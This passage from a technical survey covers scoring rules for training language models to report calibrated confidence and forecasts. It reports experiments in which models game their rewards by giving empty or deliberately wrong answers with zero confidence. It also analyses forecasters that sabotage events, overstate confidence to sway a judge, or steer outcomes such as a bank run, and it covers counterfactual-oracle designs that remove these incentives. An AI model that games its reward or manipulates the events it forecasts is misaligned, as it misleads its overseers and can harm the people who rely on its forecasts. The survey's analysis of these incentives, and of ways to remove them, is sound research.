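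The outputs also varied more than sevenfold in length, so the five versions did not use equal amounts of computation, and some of the differences between the models may come from how much they reasoned. Turtel and colleagues used the same training settings for every rule, so a rule that did poorly might do better with settings chosen for it.

Tan and colleagues, who also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, found that proper rewards that penalise overconfidence less tended to produce more confident models. The choice of proper rule evidently matters in practice, but on present evidence the choice among the common ones matters much less than whether GRPO includes that division.

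### Penalties added to the score

Many developers penalize a model for moving too far from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Turtel and colleagues left this penalty out because it makes the model balance honest forecasting against staying similar to the original.

The size of the effect depends on the penalty's weight, β. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each report q by a factor proportional to exp(expected score/β). For the Brier rule, this factor is proportional to exp(−(p − q)²/β), so the original model acts like a prior over reports. Suppose the original model's reports are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true probability is 0.9. After training, the average report is about 0.89 with β = 0.001, 0.86 with β = 0.005 and 0.80 with β = 0.02.

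A small penalty therefore does little harm. Bereket and Leskovec used a weight of 0.001 in the gene experiment, and the models trained without the division were still well calibrated. But the same weight distorts reports more under a rule with less curvature, so a developer who changes the scoring rule should adjust the penalty too.

Developers must also choose a reward for outputs that contain no usable probability. If this reward is too high, the model does best by not answering. Under the yes-or-no Brier rule, a reward of 0 would beat the expected score of an honest forecast on every uncertain question. An honest reporter's expected score is lowest when it knows nothing, at −0.25, so any reward below that removes an honest reporter's incentive not to answer. Under the logarithmic rule, the reward must be below −0.69 for two outcomes and below −4.6 for a hundred.

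Turtel and colleagues gave unusable forecasts a score at least as bad as that of the worst valid forecast: −8 for the logarithmic rule, −1 for the Brier and beta rules, and 0 for the spherical rule. At most 0.3% of the trained models' test forecasts were unusable. Ye and colleagues instead subtracted separate penalties for badly formatted answers and for calls to tools that don't exist. They proved that such penalties don't change the best achievable forecasting score, as long as some optimal forecaster can pass all the format checks.

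The penalties can still affect the course of training. Suppose seven of eight samples score about −0.5 under the logarithmic rule and the eighth is invalid and scores −8. The group's average falls to about −1.4, so all seven valid forecasts receive an advantage of about 0.9, whether they are good or bad. This is harmless on average but adds noise. The invalid sample also raises the group's standard deviation to about 2.5, so dividing by it can shrink the differences among the valid forecasts until they hardly affect the update.

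## When the reporter also chooses the answer or can act on the event

When a language model answers a question and states its confidence, it is forecasting whether its own answer is right. It can change the probability of being right by giving a different answer. A strictly proper rule makes honest confidence the best report for whichever answer the model gives, but it may give the model a reason to choose a worse answer.

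### Why a wrong answer can pay

An honest reporter with belief p expects a score of G(p), and under the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules G is highest when p is 0 or 1. If the score is a model's only reward, the model can get the highest possible score by leaving the answer blank and reporting a confidence of 0, which is much easier than finding an answer that is certain to be right.

The obvious remedy is to add a reward of 1 for a right answer, so that an honest reporter expects p + G(p). With the Brier score this is p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real confidence. With the logarithmic score the expected reward is

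p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

or p minus the entropy of p in natural units. This falls until p reaches 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, and gets back to 0 only when p is about 0.65.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic | Correctness plus spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 1.21 |
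| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.81 |

Under the logarithmic reward, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns more than any honest answer that is less than about 65% likely to be right.

### Which scores are safe to add

Suppose the reward for a right answer is λ. As p rises, the expected reward of an honest reporter changes at the rate λ + S₁(p) − S₀(p). The accompanying change in the report has no effect on this rate, because the honest report was already the best one. Damani and colleagues prove that a better answer never earns less if and only if

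S₀(p) − S₁(p) ≤ λ for every p.

The left side is −G′(p), which is largest at p = 0, so that is the only point to check. It equals 1 there for the Brier and spherical rules, so both satisfy the condition with λ = 1. It is infinite there for the logarithmic rule, so no finite reward for correctness is large enough.

Adding an amount that depends only on the outcome to the score doesn't change the best report, but it can change which answer is best. Correctness plus the Brier score equals the bundle of bets described earlier, with a weight of 2 at every threshold. A report of 0 takes none of the bets and earns 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model gains nothing by making sure its answer is wrong.

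Giving the logarithmic score a smaller weight shrinks the problem but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 0.5, a knowingly wrong answer earns a higher expected reward whenever the best honest answer is less than 31% likely to be right. That threshold falls to about 5% with a weight of 0.25 and about 0.01% with a weight of 0.1. Even a 5% threshold could do harm on hard problems, where a model learns mostly from rare successes. To remove the problem, developers must also set a minimum score. If they limit reports to between 0.001 and 0.999, which keeps the rule proper, S₀ − S₁ is at most 6.9, and any weight below about 0.14 is safe.

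A reward can pass this test and still give only a weak incentive to improve a poor answer. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% increases the expected reward by 0.05 with the correctness reward alone, but by only 0.0075 when the Brier score is added. Developers who train on very hard questions may therefore want λ above 1.

### Training with correctness plus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, to make the model unsure more often. The model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. They trained another copy on 15,000 math problems. The comparison models received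 the ordinary reward for correctness.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, as the theory predicts. On six datasets that the HotpotQA models had not trained on, the calibration error was 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with the combined reward, which is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

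The written analysis reduced error, but the reward had a larger effect. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. The correctness-trained model's error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 when they asked it to write one. RLCR also worked on two other models, though less well on Qwen3-8B, where it reduced the error from 0.36 to 0.23.

A model can be well calibrated and still answer poorly. In a variant of the mathematics training, the model first learned from 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis. On other subjects, this variant had the lowest calibration error of all the mathematics-trained models, 0.18. Its accuracy, however, was 43.8%, against 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning against this in the prompt raised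 accuracy to 49.8%.

### Whether the logarithmic reward fails in practice

Damani and colleagues built a task to provoke the failure. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. With the logarithmic reward, the model soon gave that answer to nearly every question, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and its calibration error was 0.02.

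The failure did not appear on HotpotQA. The model trained with the logarithmic reward showed no sign of giving wrong answers on purpose, even though the reward must often have favored them, since two thirds of the training questions lacked a paragraph needed for the answer. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its calibration error was 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier reward.

This may be partly because nobody suggested the trick in the HotpotQA prompt, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. But a model can find the trick unaided. When Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained for correctness and continued training it on HotpotQA with the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell from 63% to 0%.

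The difference may come from how much reward the model loses in its first steps toward the trick. A model gains from a wrong answer only if it also lowers its confidence. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right and reports 60%. If it starts giving wrong answers without changing that report, its expected reward falls by 0.12 under the Brier score alone, but by 0.84 under correctness plus the logarithmic score. The combined logarithmic reward therefore strongly discourages a model from learning the trick gradually, although a model that makes both changes at once still gains. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and model size. A more capable model might well find the trick more easily, so the HotpotQA result is weak evidence that the logarithmic reward is safe.

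### Training only the confidence

Another solution is to prevent the score from influencing the choice of answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the question first, then treat that answer as fixed and state a confidence from 0 to 10. Training adjusts only this second step, using the logarithmic score with reports limited to between 0.001 and 0.999.

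Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, reduced its calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and left its accuracy at 63.1%. The predicted failure did not appear, because the training never rewarded the model for choosing one answer over another. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the logarithmic score is safe when a model also learns what to answer.

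The improvement carried over unevenly to other questions. On a medical exam, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On a test of common sense, it stayed at about 0.29, although the trained model's confidences separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

Training only the confidence doesn't improve the answers, so developers need a separate stage for that. Damani and colleagues first trained a model for correctness, then applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning both tasks together helps, but one comparison isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

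Several papers from 2025 use a simpler reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for "I don't know". If the middle value is 0.5, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A wrong answer never earns more than "I don't know", but the model learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way and then asked it to state its confidence, the calibration error was 0.31, not much better than with the correctness reward.

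### Acting on the event after the report

An agent that forecasts an event may also be able to change it. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company that runs a prediction market on whether its new product will launch successfully. Employees who bet on failure then have a reason to sabotage the product. Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish such cases from those in which the report itself changes the outcome.

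The incentive comes from the convexity of G. Suppose an engineer believes that a product has a 60% chance of shipping on time. Under the Brier rule, an honest report has an expected score of −0.24. If the engineer can secretly make sure that the product is late, reporting 0% will earn a score of 0. Guaranteeing that it ships on time and reporting 100% would earn the same score, but sabotage is usually easier.

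Every strictly proper rule has a strictly convex G, so an honest reporter's expected score can't stay constant as the event's probability changes. Convexity is also why these rules reward gathering evidence. The score is the same whether a reporter becomes more certain by learning about the event or by controlling it.

The logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules differ in how much they reward a reporter for changing the event's probability. This table shows the gain, on Bickel's scale, when the reporter then reports the new probability.

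| Change in the event's probability | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The logarithmic rule gives the smallest reward for tipping an even chance and the largest for turning a likely event into a certain one.

The rules differ more once the report is fixed. The reporter then scores S₁(q) − S₀(q) more if the event happens than if it doesn't. For a report of 0.9, this gap is between 3.0 and 3.2 on Bickel's scale under all three rules. For a report of 0.99, it is 6.6 under the logarithmic rule, 3.9 under the Brier rule and 3.4 under the spherical rule. If a reporter has said 99% and then learns that the real chance has dropped to 50%, forcing the event to happen would raise its expected score by 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7 under those rules, respectively. The logarithmic gap has no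 upper limit, so a bounded rule is safer for a confident reporter that can still affect the event.

### Rewarding the outcome that the questioner wants

Shi and colleagues study *principal-aligned* rules, which never reward an action that is bad for the principal, the person who asks for the forecast. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that the principal in this setting only observes what happens and pays accordingly.

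For a yes-or-no event, the solution has the same form as the reward for answers. If the principal wants the event to happen, the expected score must rise with p, so S₁(q) must be at least as large as S₀(q) for every report. For the yes-or-no Brier score, a bonus of 1 when the event happens is enough. The engineer's expected score is then p², which sabotage can only lower. The logarithmic rule again needs an infinite bonus unless the principal limits the reports. The bonus leaves a risk-neutral reporter honest, but would distort a risk-averse reporter's forecast, as other stakes do.

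Aligned rules can be expensive when many people forecast. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, the principal may have to pay on the order of n times as much as without the alignment. For example, if a market pays each trader the score of their own forecast minus the score of the previous one, the total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many traders there are. But under the Brier rule, a trader who lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.3 gains 0.72 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.48 if it does. Removing that trader's incentive for sabotage takes a bonus of at least 1.2, and every other trader in the same position needs one too. The expense matters little when developers train a model, since the bonus is in points rather than money.

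A more serious limit is that the principal must know which outcome it wants and be able to observe it. The bonus encourages any action that makes the event more likely, so an engineer might ship the product on time by skipping the safety tests. Shi and colleagues extend their results to principals with uncertain preferences and forecasters with a restricted set of actions, and find a similar overpayment. For an election, the principal would want the forecaster not to interfere at all, and no strictly proper rule can achieve that through payment alone.

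### Forecasting one's own actions

In some cases, the questioner wants the reporter to make its forecast come true. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, consider a worker who must say in advance how likely she is to take a photograph by day or by night. Her preference depends on the weather:

| Weather | Probability | Value to her of working by day | Value to her of working by night |
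|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 70% | 10 | 0 |
| Cloudy | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| Rainy | 10% | 0 | 8 |

They prove that if the reward for her forecast is strictly proper, her best plan is *self-fulfilling*, meaning that when the day comes, she will want to act in a way that matches the probabilities she stated. If the reward isn't strictly proper, this fails for some workers. The result assumes that she is risk-neutral and knows the probabilities of the weather.

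The reward can change what she does, even though her forecast is accurate. If the maximum spherical reward is 5, her best choice is to forecast a 90% chance of working by day and to work at night only if it rains. If the maximum is 10, she does better by forecasting 100% and working by day even in the rain. Working in the rain loses her 8, or 0.8 on average, but she gains more than that from the larger reward for a 100% forecast.

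The worker starts to ignore the rain when the extra reward for a forecast made with certainty, compared with an honest forecast of 50%, is large enough. The threshold is about 1.7 under the logarithmic rule, 2.2 under the Brier rule and 2.5 under the spherical rule.

Oka and colleagues show that her loss cannot exceed the maximum reward, so keeping the reward small limits the loss. In their simulations, larger rewards also made workers more likely to stick to their announced plans when something unforeseen happened. This helps an organizer who has to arrange staff in advance, but it could be a problem for an AI agent that should change course when it learns something new.

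*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a reward for a forecaster whose predictions guide somebody else's decision. The reward is mainly the value of the result to the decision-maker, plus a strictly proper score that must be smaller than the difference in value between any two options. The score is then too small to give the forecaster a reason to steer the decision towards a more predictable option, but it still gives the forecaster a reason to be accurate about the best one.

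The same approach should work for an agent that both forecasts and acts, but the designer must know how close in value the agent's options can be. If two options are nearly equal in value, the score has to be tiny, and random variation in the main reward may then obscure it during training.

Developers can apply the score only to the tokens that state the probability, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did, and train the agent's actions on the main reward alone, so that training does not directly reinforce actions that make a forecast come true. This would not restrain an agent that already cares about its score and can see that such actions raise it.

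## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecaster can change an event just by publishing a forecast. If people hear that inflation will be high, they may buy goods early and push prices up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of such cases, credits Perdomo and colleagues with the term *performative prediction*. The term draws on the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it.

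Under any strictly proper rule, a reporter with this kind of influence usually scores best by misreporting. But the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules differ in how far the highest-scoring report is from the truth.

### Honest forecasts as fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the influence with a function f, where f(q) is the probability of the event if the reporter states q. The reporter knows f, but the person asking does not. In ordinary forecasting f is constant, because the report changes nothing. When f is not constant, a report is honest if it is still correct after publication, which means f(q) = q. Such a report is called a *fixed point*.

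In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5·(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

This function has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecast of 0.3 would not be honest, because the chance of a run would then be about 0.25.

A continuous f always has at least one fixed point, but an f with jumps may have none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and cases stay low if they order it and rise if they don't. A forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak, and a forecast of 50% or less leads to one, so every forecast is wrong.

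### Why the best report is not honest

The expected score of a report q is f(q)·S₁(q) + (1 − f(q))·S₀(q). Writing S₁ and S₀ in terms of the expected-score function G turns this into

G(q) + (f(q) − q)·G′(q).

As q rises, the expected score changes at the rate

(f(q) − q)·G″(q) + f′(q)·G′(q),

where f′ is the slope of f. The term with G″ is the usual incentive to be accurate. The term with f′ is an incentive to make the event easier to predict. At the best report between 0 and 1 the two terms cancel, which gives

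q − f(q) = f′(q)·G′(q)/G″(q).

Suppose the honest report is 0.8, and each percentage point added to the report makes the event 0.2 points more likely, so f(q) = 0.64 + 0.2q. Solving the condition for each rule gives these results:

| Rule | Best report | Event's probability after that report | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.044 |
| Brier | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Spherical | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

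Under the Brier rule, the reporter's expected score is −0.154 for reporting 0.90 and −0.16 for honestly reporting 0.8. Under the spherical rule, the expected score rises with the report q until q = 1, so the reporter claims certainty.

If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the error goes the other way. With a slope of −0.2 and the same honest report, the best report under the Brier rule is about 0.76, but the event then has a probability of 0.81.

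This order of the rules holds beyond the example because it follows from the shape of G. Under all three rules G is symmetric and has zero slope at one half, so for a report q above one half, G′(q) is the area under the curvature G″ between one half and q. The Brier rule's curvature is constant, so this area is (q − ½)·G″(q), and the ratio G′/G″ is q − ½. The logarithmic rule's curvature rises towards certainty, so the area is smaller than (q − ½)·G″(q) and the ratio is below q − ½. The spherical rule's curvature falls towards certainty, so the ratio is above q − ½.

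| Rule | G′(q)/G″(q) | At 0.6 | At 0.9 | At 0.99 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | q(1 − q)·ln(q/(1 − q)) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Brier | q − ½ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Spherical | (2q − 1)·(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Multiplying a rule by a constant scales G′ and G″ by the same factor, so these figures don't change. Adding a bonus for one outcome changes them because it raises G′ without affecting G″.

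An error that is small in percentage points can still be large in odds. If the honest report is 0.99 and the slope is again 0.2, the best report under the logarithmic rule implies a 0.4% chance that the event does not happen, when the real chance is 0.9%. The Brier and spherical rules do worse, since the best report under both is 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues count the logarithmic rule's bounded error in log odds as an advantage.

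In the bank-run example, the best report under the Brier and spherical rules is that a run is certain, which makes its actual probability 94.6%. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report is about 97%, which makes the actual probability 94%. All three rules therefore reward the newspaper's AI for starting a panic, although it could have honestly reported a 10% chance of a run.

### How large the errors can be

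Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such dishonesty is normal. At an honest report between 0 and 1, q − f(q) is zero, so the report can be the best one only if f′ or G′ is also zero there. Either a small change in the report must have no influence, or the honest report must lie at the lowest point of G, which is one half for the usual rules. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that either condition holds at an honest report is zero, and the same is true with many outcomes.

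They also show that if the slope of f stays between −L and L, the error is at most L times the largest value in the table above. The reported probability can be off by at most about 0.22·L under the logarithmic rule and 0.5·L under the Brier rule. (They give 0.316·L and 0.707·L because they measure the distance between lists that contain the probabilities of both outcomes.) In their simulations of yes-or-no events, the worst errors reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5.

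They then simulated the Brier rule with five outcomes and randomly drawn linear functions f. Over 948 runs, the average distance between the reported and the true probabilities was 0.100, which is about the distance when, for example, one probability is 7 percentage points too high and another is 7 points too low. In a quarter of the runs the error was above 0.138. The error correlated more strongly with how far the honest report was from giving all outcomes equal probability (0.41) than with how strongly the report influenced the outcome (0.31). Random functions provide little evidence of how much influence real forecasts have, so these figures show only that the errors need not be negligible.

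For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows L can make the error as small as desired by using an exponential rule. If G′(q) = e^(Kq), then G″(q) = K·e^(Kq), so G′(q)/G″(q) = 1/K at every report q. With slopes up to 0.2, setting K = 20 keeps the error within one percentage point.

This guarantee makes the stakes extremely uneven. The loss from a small misreport is proportional to G″, so with K = 20 the same misreport loses about 22,000 times as much at a belief of 0.75 as at 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with a similar guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They expect a model trained this way to forecast badly where the stakes are low. The Beta(8, 8) reward, which did worst in Turtel and colleagues' experiment, had a milder form of this problem.

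With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L. A belief about three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and G has contour lines across that triangle. The reporter can move its report along a contour without changing G(q). If f responds by shifting the true probabilities in a direction that increases G, the reporter gains by misreporting. Changing the rule moves the contours but doesn't eliminate them. For weak influence, however, the proof shows only that the unavoidable error is at least about 1.3% of L, so a rule much better than the standard ones may exist.

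### Which honest forecast the reporter prefers

Even a rule that kept every report honest would score some fixed points higher than others. An honest reporter earns G(q), so in the bank-run example the fixed point at 0.6 earns the least, while those at 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the most. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed point between others never earns the most. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a powerful forecaster could therefore push the world towards predictable states even when they are bad for people.

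An exponential rule breaks the tie because its G rises or falls over the whole range. When K is large, the best report is near the highest fixed point (a panic) if G′(q) = e^(Kq), and near the lowest (no panic) if G′(q) = −e^(−Kq). The designer must therefore know which outcome is better, as with the principal-aligned rules that Shi and colleagues studied.

### Training that ignores the influence

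A reporter has no incentive to steer events if it is myopic, meaning that it treats the event's probability as given while it chooses its report. It then moves its report to the current f(q), and can stop only at a fixed point. With f(q) = 0.64 + 0.2q and a first report of 0.5, the next reports are 0.74, 0.788 and 0.798, approaching 0.8. In the bank-run example, a first report of 0.5 leads down to 0.1, while a first report of 0.65 leads up to 0.9. The final reports are honest, but the probability of a run depends on an arbitrary starting point. If f is too steep, the reports may never settle.

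Whether ordinary training is myopic depends on how it computes the update. Suppose a model outputs a probability q, an outcome follows, and the developers differentiate the score with respect to q while holding the outcome fixed. The average update is then proportional to (f(q) − q)·G″(q). It lacks the term f′(q)·G′(q), so it is zero only at an honest report, where f(q) = q. Supervised training of this kind is therefore myopic even when the forecasts influence the data.

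Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO instead reinforce whichever reports scored well, regardless of why. If each sampled report affects its own outcome, the missing term returns and training leads to the dishonest optimum. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the same happens with Q-learning, which estimates the score that follows each report and picks the report with the highest estimate. It also happens when developers choose among myopic training methods by total score, because this selects for methods that exploit the reports' influence on outcomes.

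None of this affected the forecasting experiments of Ye, Turtel and their colleagues, because they trained on questions whose outcomes didn't depend on the model's reports. But a model trained only on past events may behave differently once it has information that people are acting on its forecasts. Hudson lists this among the ways a model could come to steer events without anyone training it to. Another is that the model learns to search through possible reports and pick the one with the highest expected score. A third is competition between models, in which those that steer events score better and survive.

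Training can also change the outcome directly when a model forecasts its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned language models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict themselves in narrow cases, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

The same problem arises more slowly with reward models. If developers refit a reward model on human judgements of answers from the language model it helped to train, its earlier predictions have shaped its new training data. Each refit treats the recorded judgements as fixed, so it is myopic in the sense above. The scoring rule therefore does not reward influencing later data, although repeated rounds of training may still drift in an undesirable direction.

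### A judge who reads the stated confidence

The most likely place for this problem in current training is a judge who sees how confident the model claims to be. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers, and passes wrong answers with probability 0.1 + 0.4q, where q is the stated confidence. A model that believes its answer has a 20% chance of being right then faces

f(q) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.4q) = 0.26 + 0.32q.

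The honest forecast of the verdict is 0.38, but under the Brier score alone, the best report is 0.28, because reporting lower confidence makes a failing verdict easier to predict.

Adding a reward of 1 for a passing verdict raises the best report to 0.72, and the judge then passes the answer 49% of the time. The bonus adds 1 to G′, so the condition for the best report becomes q − f(q) = f′(q)·q, and the model overstates its confidence whenever a higher report makes the judge more likely to pass the answer. Damani and colleagues' combined reward is safe when an exact string comparison decides which answers are right, but here it rewards overconfidence.

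The simplest remedy is to hide the model's reported probability from the judge. The report then has no effect on the verdict, so f is flat, although the answer's wording may still persuade the judge.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to make f flat for forecasts of real-world events. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions, and their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

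1. The system writes its forecast.
2. With a small probability, a random draw hides the forecast from everyone for good. This is an *erasure*.
3. After an erasure, an automatic process waits for the outcome and gives the system a proper score.
4. Without an erasure, the system receives a reward of 0 whatever happens, and people read the forecast.

A forecast can earn a score only if nobody reads it, so under any strictly proper scoring rule the system does best by honestly reporting what it thinks would happen if nobody read its answer.

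Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. A forecast that allowed for its own influence would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those that people read.

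The question that the counterfactual oracle answers may be the right one for warnings, though an investor would ask a different one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An honest fixed point would report only the danger that remains after the warning.

The method also requires automatic scoring that resists manipulation, and the answer to an erased question must still become known. The system learns nothing from being asked whether a treatment works, for example, unless someone tries the treatment after an erasure. Users must not put an erased question to another oracle either, since the original oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people read the other oracle's answer. If one forecast in a hundred is erased, training takes a hundred times as many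 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model of the world. People can then read every answer, but the answers are only as good as that model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that its users consider safe. This restricts the damage a manipulative answer could do, but a forecast can still fulfill itself. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

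### Scoring the error alone

The expected Brier loss is (q − f(q))² + f(q)·(1 − f(q)). The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it causes trouble because the reporter can reduce it by making the event more certain. If the questioner could subtract that term, only the first, which measures the reporter's error, would remain.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* does this by estimating the term from repeated outcomes. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same report, each 1 or 0, its estimate simplifies to

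(q − y₁)·(q − y₂),

which has an average of exactly (q − f(q))². The reporter minimises this loss by reporting a fixed point, and every fixed point is equally good, so it has no reason to prefer a panic.

But the outcomes must be separate draws. Traffic may be forecast under similar conditions on many days, but a particular bank fails or survives only once. Two judges' verdicts on the same answer aren't separate draws either, because both depend on whether the answer is right.

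Another approach is to penalise dishonesty directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models audits whose expected penalty grows as the report moves further from p, the event's probability before the forecast. Chan proves that no finite penalty makes honesty optimal under any strictly proper rule, except when p is 0, 0.5 or 1. A small lie adds almost nothing to the expected penalty but still improves the score.

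Large costs do shrink the lie. Suppose the expected audit cost is (k/2)·(q − p)² and the forecast pulls the event's probability towards itself with slope α. Chan's solution for the Brier rule is then

q − p = α·(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α).

With p = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the best report is 0.90 without audits, 0.81 with k = 10 and 0.801 with k = 100.

In this setting, Chan found no single best rule among the logarithmic, Brier and spherical ones. The logarithmic rule's advantage depends on its high curvature. When a large audit cost is the main thing keeping reports honest, the size of the lie depends mainly on G′, which is largest for the logarithmic rule. Chan also simulated self-defeating forecasts, such as when voters stay home because their candidate seems certain to win. In those simulations, the Brier and spherical rules kept reports closer to p than the logarithmic rule did. But publishing such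 a forecast changes the event's probability from p, so a report close to p is not necessarily accurate.

Chan proposes paying a flat fee and relying on the audit alone. This could work for a financial institution whose documents an investigator can subpoena. It is harder to apply to an AI system, as Chan acknowledges, because the auditor needs a way to tell what the honest report would have been.

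### Forecasts for each possible decision

A forecast often affects the outcome only through somebody's decision. The reporter can then forecast the outcome of each option separately, such as the number of Covid-19 cases with social distancing and without it. Each of these forecasts has a single correct answer that publication does not change, so the problem is well defined even where an unconditional forecast would always be wrong.

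But people observe only the outcome of the option they choose, which gives the forecaster a new way to cheat, as Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better option has only a 0.2 chance of success and forecasts the other accurately, the decision-maker picks the worse option. The false forecast is then never scored, and the forecaster expects a higher score of −0.19 from the accurate one.

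A forecaster can profit from this even when it is paid only for improving on earlier forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that wants to invest in solar or wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only one third. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the expert instead reports one third for solar but claims that wind is sure to lose money, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

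Chen and colleagues prove that a forecaster has a strict incentive to report honestly on every option only if the decision-maker gives each option some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker can then pay the forecaster's score divided by the probability it gave to choosing that option. The score for an option with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100 when that option is chosen, so on average every option counts equally and the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. However, the decision-maker must sometimes take an option it believes is bad, which is acceptable for the layout of a website but not for a dangerous operation. The large, rare payments would also make the training signal very noisy.

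If the decision-maker always takes the best option, it can elicit less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove that it can then give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best option and its expected value to the decision-maker, but nothing else about the outcome. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would tempt the expert to recommend predictable options. The rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the decision-maker offers shares at gradually rising prices, the expert buys until the price reaches what a share is worth, which reveals the expected value. The combined reward from the previous section, the value of the result plus a small proper score, can elicit more only because the options are assumed to differ in value by at least a known amount.

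The equivalent of paying an AI system in shares is rewarding it for good results, so the developers must be able to judge how good a result was. Hudson objects that this is often difficult and that it fails if the outcome changes what the judges value or whether they report honestly.

### Competing forecasters

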